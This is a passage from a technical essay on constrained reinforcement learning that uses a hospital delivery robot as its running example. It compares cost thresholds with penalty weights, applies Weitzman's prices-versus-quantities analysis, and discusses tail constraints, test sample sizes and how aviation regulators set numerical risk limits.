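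We can replace the two requirements with fixed bonuses for being at the outer locations, and make a step in the centre worth 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the centre, which leaves too little for the other two locations. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that location permanently. If both equal 1, every policy, including the right one, is equally good.

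Such ties arise because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no randomness, while a constrained one often needs randomness. When it does, the right multiplier must leave the random policy tied with at least one policy that never randomises. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, so a player cannot work out from the opponent's odds that they should play the same way.

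The Lagrangian method handles a tie by alternating between the tied policies. In the two-policy example, suppose d = 10, the step size is 0.01 and the weight λ starts at 0.45. The robot is bold in the first round, with a cost of 40, so λ rises by 0.01 × 30 to 0.75. It is then cautious for three rounds while λ falls to 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, and the cycle repeats. One round in four is bold, so the average cost is 10 and the average reward is 15. But if the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, she gets either the cautious policy or the bold one, which has four times the permitted cost.

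Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore have the program keep updating the weight, λ, after training. They give the agent the current λ as an extra input and train it to act well for every value of λ. In use, λ records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run, and that its average reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In a simulation, they required an agent to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

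### Whether a designer wants a mixture

The mixture is fine if the cost is electricity, because the bill depends only on the total. If the cost is collisions, the robot reaches four times the limit on a quarter of its runs, and the people in the corridor during those runs bear all the risk. A designer who chose 10 because she believed harm becomes serious above that level would probably say the mixture defeats the purpose. She should have written the constraint to apply to each run, because that was her requirement.

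*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises a different objection, that in many applications randomisation is "just too hard to sell". If chance decides what each visitor to a website sees, or how a car drives, people will ask who is accountable and why they were treated that way. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the behaviour reproducible, but people would still have those questions. But ruling out randomness can reduce the reward, in the worst case by the entire difference between the best and the worst policy. Even checking whether any non-random policy meets the thresholds is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large problems.

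Ruling out mixtures also brings the dents back. Suppose the robot has a third policy, with reward 14 and cost 10. The mixture earns 15 at the same cost, but a designer who will not accept a mixture would be happy with 14. A threshold of 10 selects this third policy. No weight does, because the policy beats the cautious one only if λ is below 0.4 and the bold one only if λ is above about 0.53. Designers who insist on predictable behaviour therefore have the most to gain from a threshold.

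### Searching for a weight in practice

A weight that exists can still be expensive to find. In the search for a pruning weight that took Ramirez and colleagues seven training runs, the network recognised handwritten digits and the target was 50% of its parameters in use, to within one percentage point. They halved the interval between weights on a logarithmic scale:

| Training run | Weight | Parameters in use | Training accuracy |
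|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The search found a weight that worked, so this experiment shows how long finding one takes, not what weights cannot achieve. One run took about eight minutes, and adjusting the weight during training added less than 2% to that time, so a constrained method that succeeds at the first attempt saves most of an hour. The saving would matter much more for a network that takes weeks to train. The researchers also say that pruning too far, as in the second run, made the network perform worse, but their table hardly supports this, since training accuracy is within 0.04 percentage points of perfect in every row.

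Their classifier with the 70% requirement uses a straight line to separate 400 points in a plane into two classes. The requirement conflicts with accuracy because each class actually contains half the points. They tried the same 20 numbers, zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, both as fixed weights and as step sizes.

Used as fixed weights, the 14 smallest values left the average probability between 50% and about 54%. The next value, 2.15, raised it to 75% and cut accuracy to 74%, and the five larger values raised it to between 89% and 99.5%. The 15 step sizes that met the requirement all gave an accuracy of 84%. One of the five that failed was zero, which is the same as training without a constraint.

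In a footnote, the researchers concede that a finer sweep might well find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. Their own results make that likely, as the Lagrangian method settled on a weight of 1.83 in nearly every successful run. Trying the same numbers as both weights and step sizes is also somewhat arbitrary, because the two have different units. The experiment does show how much room for error each choice leaves. Step sizes from about 0.002 to 100 all worked, a range of more than 40,000 to 1, whereas a suitable weight has to lie somewhere in a range of about 2 to 1.

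In the weight sweeps of Spoor and colleagues, a fixed weight that missed the threshold sometimes lost little reward. On a task in which a simulated robot circles inside a boundary, with a cost limit of 25, the best fixed weight gave a cost of only 4.75 and a reward of 45.2. A Lagrangian method with the damping that Stooke and colleagues proposed came much closer to the limit, with a cost of 23.37, but its reward of 46.1 was higher by less than the usual variation between runs. On another task, driving to a goal under a limit of 10, the damped method far exceeded the limit, ending with a cost of 27.

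### Why constrained training can oscillate

The example with sines and cosines also explains some of the instability of Lagrangian methods. For every fixed weight, the sum is shaped like an arch, so each update moves x downhill, away from the constrained solution near the top. When x gets too high, the cost exceeds the threshold and the weight grows until it pushes x back down, past the solution. The weight then shrinks and x rises again. Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain method either circles the solution in this way or gets stuck at one end of the interval.

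To fix this, they recommend the damping that Stooke and colleagues used. It is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a term such as (ρ/2)(sin x − ε)² to the sum, with ρ > 0. This term is zero at the constrained solution and grows on both sides of it. For ε = 0.6, any ρ above about 2 turns the top of the arch into a small valley with the constrained solution at the bottom. With strong damping, the method converged to arcsin ε at all eight thresholds they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. A fixed weight could not have done this, because the added term contains the threshold.

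Damping does not remove every kind of oscillation. Training a large model involves estimating the cost from a small batch of data at each step, so noise in those estimates also moves the weight. Damping also adds settings, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that having to tune them for each new problem discourages people from using constrained methods.

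## If the trade-off curve is uncertain, is it safer to fix the threshold or the weight?

A designer who knows the trade-off curve can get the same behaviour from a threshold or a weight, except where the curve has dents or ties. The choice matters more if she has only a rough estimate of the curve. A fixed threshold keeps harm at the level she chose, so any error in her estimate changes the implied weight, whereas with a fixed weight the error changes the amount of harm. The threshold is safer if further harm becomes much worse beyond some level. If each unit of harm is about as bad as the last, the weight usually does better on average. Economists worked this out in the 1970s while comparing pollution limits with pollution taxes.

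### Weitzman's comparison

In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) considers a planner who wants a firm to produce something useful, such as cleaner air. She can order a fixed quantity, or she can offer a price per unit and let the firm choose the most profitable quantity. If she knew everything, she would find the quantity at which the last unit's benefit equals its production cost. Ordering that quantity would then give the same result as offering a price equal to that cost, provided the problem is convex.

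The planner has to give her instruction before anyone knows exactly what production will cost. A firm ordered to produce a fixed quantity does so even if production turns out to be expensive, while a firm that responds to a price produces less when production is expensive and more when it is cheap. Neither quantity is exactly right in hindsight, so Weitzman asks which comes closer on average.

His answer depends on marginal cost and marginal benefit, the production cost and the benefit of one more unit. He approximates both by straight lines near the planned quantity and lets the uncertainty shift the cost line up or down. The expected advantage of the price over the order is then

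Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of marginal cost, which measures the planner's uncertainty about it. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive because each unit is more expensive than the last. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each unit does less good than the last. The planner does better with a price if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and with an order if marginal cost is less steep.

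To derive the formula, suppose marginal cost is higher than expected by a. Under a price, the firm cuts output by a/C″. If marginal benefit were constant, this would be the ideal response, and it would gain a²/(2C″) compared with producing the ordered quantity. But marginal benefit rises as output falls, so the units the firm no longer makes were worth more than the price. This reduces the gain by −B″a²/(2C″²). The average of a² is σ², so subtracting the average loss from the average gain gives Δ.

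For the hospital robot, the good is avoided collisions. Producing it means giving up reward, and the benefit is the harm prevented. The order becomes a threshold and the price becomes a weight. The training algorithm takes the place of the firm because it finds the best policy on the actual curve, whatever the designer believed about it. So a weight does better than a threshold if the implied price changes faster along the curve than the harm of one more collision does.

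### A robot with an uncertain curve

In a variant of the smooth-curve example, the robot's best reward is k√c for c collisions per 1,000 trips, where k is equally likely to be 15 or 25. The designer does not know which, because she has never tested the robot's sensors in this building. She thinks each collision does harm worth 5 points. With the average k of 20, she would choose a threshold of 4 or a weight of 5.

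A threshold of c collisions implies a penalty weight of k/(2√c), so a threshold of 4 implies a weight of k/4. If the weight is fixed at 5 instead, the robot adds collisions until the implied weight falls to 5, which happens at c = (k/10)².

| Choice | k | Collisions | Reward | Implied price | Reward minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 4 | 15 | 4 | 30 | 3.75 | 10 |
| Threshold of 4 | 25 | 4 | 50 | 6.25 | 30 |
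| Weight of 5 | 15 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 5 | 11.25 |
| Weight of 5 | 25 | 6.25 | 62.5 | 5 | 31.25 |

Fixing the threshold loses 1.25 points whether k is 15 or 25. When k is 15, the robot uses its full allowance even though the last collisions each gain less than the 5 points of harm they do. When k is 25, the robot passes up collisions that would each gain more than 5 points.

Weitzman's formula gives the same figure. The implied price at four collisions is 1.25 above or below its average, so σ² is 1.25². With k = 20, the price at four collisions falls by 0.625 per extra collision, so C″ is 0.625. Since every collision does the same harm, B″ is zero, and Δ = 1.25²/(2 × 0.625) = 1.25.

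Fixing the weight is better here, even though it can lead to 6.25 collisions, over 50% more than the threshold allows. A designer who is uneasy about that probably thinks the sixth collision is worse than the first.

### When harm rises steeply

Suppose instead that the first four collisions do 5 points of harm each, but each further one requires a maintenance call-out that is as bad as losing 20 points. The results with the threshold do not change, so its average net value is still 20. With a weight of 5, the robot still nets 11.25 if k is 15. If k is 25, it earns 62.5 points and does 20 + 2.25 × 20 = 65 points of harm, for a net value of −2.5. The average net value with the weight is therefore 4.375.

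Part of this gap arises because 5 is now a poor choice of weight. A designer who knew about the call-outs could raise it to 6.25. The robot would then have four collisions if k is 25 and 1.44 if k is 15, and the average net value would be 20.4, slightly better than with the threshold. But this works only if k cannot exceed 25. If k were 30, the robot would have 5.76 collisions and a net value of 16.8, compared with 40 under the threshold. The designer therefore has to know how steep the curve could be to get the same protection from a weight, while she only has to know where harm jumps to set the threshold.

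A much gentler rise in harm is enough to favour the threshold. Suppose one more collision does 5 points of harm at a rate of four, and this harm increases steadily with the rate. By Weitzman's formula, a threshold of 4 beats a weight of 5 if the harm increases by more than 0.625 points with each additional collision. An exact calculation puts the cutoff at about 0.615. With that increase, one more collision does about 7.5 points of harm at a rate of eight, only about 2.5 more than at four.

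Weitzman gives the example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. He also imagines an emergency rescue that needs a particular number of flights. Nobody would run the rescue by announcing a price per flight and waiting to see how many planes arrived, even though that would be the cheapest way to get however many came.

The formula also favours orders when marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small error in the price causes a large error in the quantity. For the robot, marginal cost is flat along a straight stretch of the trade-off curve, like the one between the cautious and the bold policy. At a sharp corner, a range of weights produces the same behaviour, so it hardly matters which number the designer fixes. Weitzman concludes that prices "can be a disastrous choice of instrument far more often than quantities can". This is a good reason to start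 with a threshold when the designer knows little about the curve.

### Combining a threshold with a price

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed a hybrid. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, describe its simplest version. The regulator issues a fixed number of tradable pollution licences. A firm pays a charge on each unit of pollution above what its licences allow, or receives a subsidy, no larger than the charge, for each unused licence. The licences guard against very high pollution, and the subsidy gives firms a reason to clean up further when doing so is cheap.

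Suppose the robot is allowed four collisions, gains 5 points for each collision fewer than four, and loses 20 for each one beyond four. If k is 15, it reduces its collisions to 2.25. If k is 25, it stops at four, because a fifth would gain about 6 points and incur the 20-point penalty. When call-outs make extra collisions more harmful, this scheme averages 20.625, better than the threshold or either weight. It also lets the robot exceed the limit when keeping to it would sacrifice too much. If k turned out to be 100, the robot would have 6.25 collisions, since holding it to four would lose more than 20 points for each collision avoided.

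Without the subsidy, the penalty applies only to collisions above four, so the robot has no reason to go below four, even if the last few collisions gain it very little.

Weitzman (1978), in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, derived a smoother hybrid, in which the best payment to a firm is a price per unit minus a penalty of (q/2) × (output − target)². This is a pure price if q is zero, and in effect an order to produce the target if q is very large. When the uncertainties are unrelated, the best q equals the curvature of the benefits. On this account, weights and thresholds are the two ends of a range, and the best choice usually lies between them.

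With a single firm, the regulator can do better still by charging it for the harm itself. If the price of each unit of pollution equals the damage that unit does, the firm chooses the right amount whatever its costs turn out to be. Kennedy and colleagues credit this result to Dasgupta and others, and to Kaplow and Shavell. The robot's hybrid did so well because its 5 and 20 points matched the harm exactly.

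Weitzman conceded in 1974 that simplicity was the only reason to compare just a single price with a single quantity, since a full schedule is hard to draw up and to explain to a firm. In training, the schedule doesn't have to be explained, because after each round the program can set the weight to the harm that one more collision would do at the current rate. But the schedule is still hard to draw up, because the designer has to describe the harm at every collision rate, and she may struggle to name even one acceptable rate.

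With several robots, a shared schedule of rising charges can lose more reward than necessary, because one robot may give up 20 points to avoid a collision while another fails to avoid one that would take only 5. Tradable licences fix this by making every robot face the same charge for one more collision. A single fixed weight does so too, and if the robots' curves vary independently, their errors partly cancel in the total. Weitzman's 1974 paper finds a stronger case for prices, which correspond to weights here, when there are many independent producers.

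### Limits of the analogy

Weitzman's planner chooses once and cannot revise the choice for some time. He says that his comparison would be irrelevant if she could adjust her instructions continually and firms responded at once. A designer with a fast simulator can adjust almost that freely. If a weight of 5 leads to 6.25 collisions, she can raise the weight and train again, and a Lagrangian method makes such adjustments automatically. The choice between threshold and weight matters more when retraining is expensive, or when the robot keeps learning in a building nobody has measured. Baldursson and von der Fehr (2004) found that taking irreversibility into account did not change the results qualitatively.

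A limit can also change according to a rule set in advance. Newell and Pizer's *Indexed regulation* compares fixed limits on carbon dioxide emissions with limits that rise and fall with a country's economic output, and finds that neither is clearly better for every country. If the hospital allows four collisions per 1,000 trips instead of a fixed number per week, its limit is already indexed to the number of trips.

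The examples so far also assume that the designer knows how much harm a collision does. Uncertainty about harm does not affect Weitzman's formula as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about production cost. Adar and Griffin (1976) also found that some kinds of uncertainty can affect the choice of instrument while others should not. But in a hospital, uncertainty about harm may well be related to uncertainty about k. Suppose k is 25 in crowded buildings, where pushing past people saves a lot of time, and 15 in quiet ones. A collision does 7 points of harm in crowded buildings and 3 in quiet ones, so the average is still 5. The threshold of 4 still averages 20, but the weight of 5 now averages 17.25, because it permits the most collisions where they do the most harm. Weitzman's corrected formula for such cases gives the same difference of 2.75.

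The straight-line approximation also has limits. It worked well for the robot with steadily rising harm but cannot describe a sudden jump. Uncertainty can also change the slope of marginal cost, as it does when k multiplies the whole curve, instead of only shifting the curve up or down. Watson and Ridker (1984), in *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty*, replaced the straight lines with curves estimated from data and used errors that multiply costs. Weitzman showed that greater uncertainty about the slope of marginal cost strengthens the case for an order, other things being equal.

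A recent reply, *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026), drops the restriction to simple instruments. The regulator may use any schedule of prices and knows the average harm per unit of consumption, but she does not know whether the people who most want the good also do the most harm with it. If she wants the best result in the worst case, her best policy is a ceiling on consumption. Kang's main example is vaccination, where the side effect is a benefit, so the best policy is a mandate instead of a ceiling. A payment attracts the people most eager to be vaccinated, and if they already avoid crowds, it may do little to protect anyone else. If the regulator knows that the most eager people are also the most likely to spread the disease, a uniform payment becomes the best policy. Kang also reports that worst-case reasoning favours quantity controls under the kind of uncertainty Weitzman studied.

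The same reasoning suggests a cap for a robot that may gain the most time by rushing through the wards where collisions are most dangerous. The argument is weaker for a designer who cares about average results and has good reason to think the worst case is unlikely.

A brief search turned up no machine-learning paper that uses Weitzman's comparison to choose between a threshold and a weight. A designer with a simulator could test it by training robots both ways in a range of buildings and comparing their reward minus harm.

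## How does a requirement in words become a measurable constraint?

The examples so far limited the hospital robot to four collisions per 1,000 trips without specifying how to count collisions. A designer usually starts with a vaguer requirement, such as "the robot should rarely hit people". To turn this into a threshold, she has to decide what counts as a hit, which situations to include, how long to count for, which statistic of the counts to limit, and how sure she must be that the robot meets the limit. A threshold of 4 could be strict or lenient depending on these five choices.

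### From "rarely" to a limit

"Hit" could mean any contact or only contact above a certain force. The designer must also decide whether a robot that leans on someone for fifty time steps has hit them once or fifty times. Safety Gym counts every unsafe step, so it would count fifty. Ray and colleagues count at most one violation per step, however many unsafe things the robot does in it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a later set of tasks, Safety-Gymnasium, and adds up the different kinds of violation. Both teams set the limit at 25 per episode, but a robot that does two unsafe things at once reaches it twice as fast under the second team's method.

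The limit also needs a time window. Safety Gym's episodes last 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode lets a robot be unsafe 2.5% of the time. An average count scales in proportion to the window, so four collisions per 1,000 trips equals 0.4 per 100. The probability of at least one collision doesn't scale this way. If each trip independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, that probability is 9.5% over 100 trips and 63% over 1,000.

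The average also depends on how often the robot encounters each situation. Suppose it has one collision per 1,000 trips at quiet times and 13 during visiting hours, when it makes a quarter of its trips. Its average is 4, so it meets the limit, although visitors face more than three times that rate. If the hospital moved half of the trips to visiting hours, the average would rise to 7 without any change in how the robot drives. Tetteh and Fleming used the same settings to train a simulated robot among different numbers of hazards. The worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 41 with one hazard and 397 with sixteen. The exact figures are unreliable because they trained only one robot for each number of hazards, and the result for two hazards did not fit the trend.

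Finally, nobody can observe the robot's true collision rate, because any test covers a limited number of trips. The designer therefore has to specify how much confidence she wants as well as how many collisions she allows. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the expected cost in its constraint, and its safety theorem separately gives the probability that every policy selected during learning satisfies that constraint.

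A finished version of the requirement might read: "During visiting hours in the main building, the robot may touch people with more than a stated force at most four times per 1,000 trips on average, and a test must show this with 95% confidence." The limit of four depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is a separate question.

### Mean, chance and tail constraints

"On average" in that sentence is a choice of statistic. Let X be the cost of a single episode, which varies from one episode to the next. The average cost C is then the expected value of X, written E[X]. With a threshold of d, the designer can choose among these constraints:

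- mean constraint: E[X] ≤ d
- chance constraint: P(X > d) ≤ δ
- tail constraint: CVaR_α(X) ≤ d

The chance constraint says that at most a share δ of episodes may exceed d. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. Its formula is

CVaR_α(X) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(0, X − ν)] / α.

The best ν is the cost that separates the worst episodes from the rest, known as the value at risk. The second term adds the average amount by which the worst episodes exceed this value. Tetteh and Fleming write 0.1 for the worst 10%, which would be 0.9 in the notation of *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015).

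Consider three robots with episodes of 1,000 steps:

| Unsafe steps | Mean | Episodes above 25 | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 1,000 in one episode of 40, otherwise none | 25 | 2.5% | 250 |
| 30 in one episode of 5, otherwise none | 6 | 20% | 30 |

In the second row, the worst 10% of the 40 episodes is four episodes, one with 1,000 unsafe steps and three with none, so the average is 250. The formula gives the same result with ν = 0, since 25/0.1 = 250.

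All three robots satisfy a mean constraint of 25. The robot that is occasionally unsafe for an entire episode also passes a chance constraint with δ = 10%, because this happens in at most 10% of episodes, but the robot that goes five steps over the limit in every fifth episode fails it. Both fail a tail constraint of 25 on the worst 10% of episodes. The designer could admit the second robot by raising the limit to 30, but admitting the first would require a limit of 250.

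Chow and colleagues recommend chance constraints when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot colliding with an obstacle. If any collision is a failure, limiting how often collisions happen may be enough. But a chance constraint doesn't account for how far the cost exceeds its threshold, so they prefer conditional value at risk where rare losses can be very large, as in finance.

A tail constraint is the strictest of these options at the same d. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that a low conditional value at risk means a low value at risk. If the worst 10% of episodes average at most 25, then at most 10% of episodes can exceed 25. The overall mean must also be at most 25, because it can't be higher than the mean of the worst episodes.

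Most constrained training methods constrain the mean, which can leave a long tail of episodes far above the limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested robots trained with five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. The limit was 25, and each robot ran 100 episodes. The worst 10% of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the algorithms also exceeded the limit on average, so the long tail was only part of the problem. One algorithm met the mean constraint on one task, with a mean of 19, but its worst episodes averaged 139. In a later experiment, robots that pushed a box had a mean of 20 and a tail value of 204.

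Constraining the tail during training can help. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two earlier methods of this kind led to fewer violations than methods that constrain the mean. However, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter or tail-aware constraints on navigation among many hazards, and in all four the reward fell towards zero while the tail stayed far above its limit. On running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the tail within its limit without losing the reward. They suggest that training can control the tail only if the robot can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In one navigation task, only 7% of episodes were safe. But at least one method controlled the tail in each running task and none did in any navigation task, so another difference between the two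 kinds of task could also explain the results.

### Thresholds that read as rates

Even with a mean constraint, a designer may not know whether a cost of 25 is high or low. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2022) avoids this problem by using only indicator costs, which equal 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The average of an indicator over all time steps is the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour. "In lava at most 1% of the time" then becomes a threshold of 0.01, and the designer doesn't need to train an unconstrained agent first to learn what costs are typical.

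Discounting would obscure this meaning, but the designer can recover it. Dividing the expected discounted sum of an indicator by Z, the sum of the discount factors over the episode, gives the rate of the behaviour, with early steps weighted more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a long episode, Z is about 100, so a rate of 1% corresponds to a discounted threshold of about 1. In practice, Roy and colleagues averaged the indicators over recent steps, giving each step equal weight.

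They were interested in characters for video games. In their Arena environment, an agent has to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava and above a minimum energy level 99% of the time. They first tried fixed weights, with seven values for each penalty between 0.1 and 10 times the scale of the main reward:

| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
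| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well at the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

A finer grid might have contained a suitable combination, but the number of runs grows sevenfold with each requirement even on this coarse one.

Roy and colleagues then used a Lagrangian method with five requirements, adding limits on speed and on time off the ground. The agent could satisfy each requirement separately while still solving the task, but with all five at once, it met the requirements and stopped reaching the goal. They therefore added a constraint that the agent must reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. While the agent falls short of this, the constraint's multiplier grows, and it replaces the usual weight on the main reward whenever it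 is larger. They also rescaled the multipliers so that these and the usual reward weight add up to 1. Without rescaling, a requirement that takes a long time to satisfy can drive its multiplier so high that learning breaks down, as happened when they temporarily required the agent never to touch the ground.

With these changes, the agent met all five requirements and reached the goal. The method also worked with four requirements on a much larger map with buildings and uneven terrain, after up to 50 million training steps. Separating reward from constraints was not enough, because the designer still had to express the task itself as a requirement with a threshold.

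A rate is also an average, so an agent that is in lava 1% of the time could be there for one entire episode in a hundred. An indicator for touching people counts a brushed sleeve and a broken arm equally. The hospital's designer could add a second indicator for forceful contact, with a much lower threshold.

### Why a limit of zero left violations

For a broken arm, the designer may well want a threshold of zero. In theory, she then doesn't need to choose a statistic. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost.

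In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained robots in Safety Gym with two constrained algorithms, one of them Lagrangian. With a cost limit of 0.5 per episode, the average cost settled at about 0.5, but with a limit of zero, the robots still violated the constraint after training had converged.

One reason is that the cost fluctuates around the limit. With a limit of 0.5, episodes below the limit can offset those above it, but no episode can have a cost below zero, so any fluctuation around a limit of zero is a violation. Another is that an indicator doesn't measure how close the robot is to a hazard. A robot that passes a centimetre from a hazard has the same cost as one across the room, so it learns about the hazard only by entering it.

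He and colleagues first tried limits below zero, which no robot can meet. The non-Lagrangian algorithm, constrained policy optimization, reached zero violations with a limit of −1 but lost much of its reward because it optimized only for the constraint. The Lagrangian algorithm did about as badly as it had with a limit of zero. They then penalized the robot for every movement towards the nearest hazard. The Lagrangian algorithm came close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward, while constrained policy optimization eliminated violations but again got little reward.

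Their own method, AutoCost, searches for an additional cost automatically. It starts with 50 small neural networks that assign extra costs based on the robot's sensors. It trains robots with each network, keeps the 10% of networks that lead to the fewest violations, and alters these at random to produce the next generation. The network they selected adds a cost when a robot is right next to a hazard. This eliminated violations in every test except one, in which constrained policy optimization failed to teach a four-legged robot anything useful. The added cost also lowered the reward. During training, the combined cost never reached its limit of zero, but the original cost did. A hand-made safety zone around the hazards also worked at the largest of four sizes, but it lowered the reward more.

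### How many trials a threshold needs

A test without violations does not show that the true rate is zero. Suppose the robot has a probability p of failing on each trip, independently of the others. It gets through n trips without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the designer needs a test that a robot with a rate of p would pass at most 5% of the time:

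(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n has to be about 3/p, which is called the rule of three. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trips without a failure. If she wants to allow one failure, she has to plan for about 4,700 trips.

Tetteh and Fleming's tests use 100 episodes. By the same rule, that many episodes without a violation would show only that fewer than about 3% of episodes have one. The robot that is unsafe for one whole episode in 40 would complete 100 episodes without a violation about 8% of the time. Counting the 100,000 steps in those episodes as separate trials would overstate the evidence, because a robot that is in a hazard at one step is likely to be there at the next.

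The lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* call a chance constraint at the 99.9% level "meaningless" unless one is sure about the tails of the distribution. Counting failures avoids assumptions about the distribution's shape, but the test trips must resemble the trips the robot will make in use. Three thousand trips through empty corridors are weak evidence of how the robot will perform during visiting hours. A simulator can run 3,000 trips overnight, but its model of the hospital may differ from the real one. The designer also can't keep retraining until a robot passes, because if she tests 20 robots that each fail once in 1,000 trips, she should expect one to pass by luck.

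### Training to a stricter limit than the requirement

If the hospital requires at most four collisions per 1,000 trips, the designer should set a lower threshold for training. A robot with a true rate of exactly four would almost never pass a test designed to show that its rate is below four. Training runs with the same threshold also end with different collision rates, which is another reason to leave a margin.

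The designer can build a safety margin into the threshold by setting it below the actual limit, as Tetteh and Fleming did with Lagrangian methods. Their running robots had cost distributions with safe tails, although they trained only one robot for each target. She can also build the margin into the event being counted by treating near misses as collisions, much as AutoCost's network does. Counting near misses makes more sense for requirements close to zero, because there is hardly any room to lower the threshold.

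The size of the margin depends on the length of the test. In 10,000 trips, a robot with a true rate of 4 collisions per 1,000 trips would have 40 collisions on average, and 29 or fewer in just under 5% of tests. The designer can therefore accept a robot with at most 29 collisions. To have a 90% chance of passing, a robot must have a true rate of about 2.3 or lower. If the test is only 1,000 trips, she can accept only a robot with no collisions, and the true rate must be about 0.1 or lower for the same chance of passing.

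The robot with the smooth curve can earn at most 20√c points at c collisions per 1,000 trips. It could earn 40 points under the requirement itself, but only about 30 if trained for the longer test and about 6 if trained for the shorter one.

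## How have acceptable levels of risk been turned into numbers?

So far, nobody has had to explain where the hospital's limit of four collisions per 1,000 trips came from. Regulators often have to explain their limits, and some have published their calculations. Aviation authorities started from an old accident rate and divided it up. The British government divided the cost of a power station by the harm of a power cut. British safety regulators set two levels of risk and told companies to keep weighing cost against risk between them. All of them traded safety for something else, though the trade-off is surprisingly hard to find in aviation.

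### One in a billion per flight hour

The makers of an airliner must show that any failure condition likely to destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, traces the figure to the 1960s, when the British Civil Aviation Authority was certifying Concorde.

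The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that roughly 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems, and concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking this would have meant adding up the probabilities of every hazard on the aircraft, which the authority found impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 failure conditions that could end in catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

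10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure of 100 conditions was not based on a count. An aircraft with 300 conditions, each exactly at the limit, would pass every individual check, but its systems would cause catastrophes at three times the intended rate. An aircraft with 99 conditions at 10⁻¹⁰ and one at 9 × 10⁻⁸ would meet the overall target but fail the check, because that one condition is 90 times its limit. Equal shares also ignore cost. If one failure is much cheaper to prevent than another, unequal shares could give the same overall safety for less money, just as the hospital could gain reward by moving part of its collision allowance from quiet buildings to crowded ones.

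The 10% figure also has an odd effect, because a worse safety record for aircraft systems would have led to a laxer limit. If systems had caused 20% of accidents, the same reasoning would have allowed each failure condition twice the probability.

By starting from the existing accident rate, the authority adopted whatever balance between safety and ticket prices airlines, passengers and earlier regulators had already struck. It did not compare lives with ticket prices anywhere in the derivation. This is reasonable when people know roughly how dangerous flying is and keep buying tickets. But the method requires an accident record, and it cannot show whether a safer balance would have been affordable.

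The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. It has kept the values because it considers the safety that aircraft have achieved in service acceptable. The limits depend on how bad the failure condition is:

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously or fatally injured | About 10⁻⁷ |
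| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 10⁻⁹ |

Each step up in severity divides the limit by 100. These steps would make every condition do the same harm on average only if a catastrophic condition were 100 times as bad as a hazardous one and 10,000 times as bad as a major one. The FAA does not claim to have made that comparison.

The FAA also restricts how these numbers can be used. A design is unacceptable if a single failure can cause a catastrophe, or if experience shows that the failure can happen, even when the calculated probability is below 10⁻⁹. Calculated values up to three times the catastrophic limit can still count as "on the order of" it. The limits "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations" and are used only to judge failures whose probability engineers can control statistically. For some evacuation equipment and emergency lighting, the FAA could not define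 scenarios in which to calculate a probability, so it exempts that equipment from the limits and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

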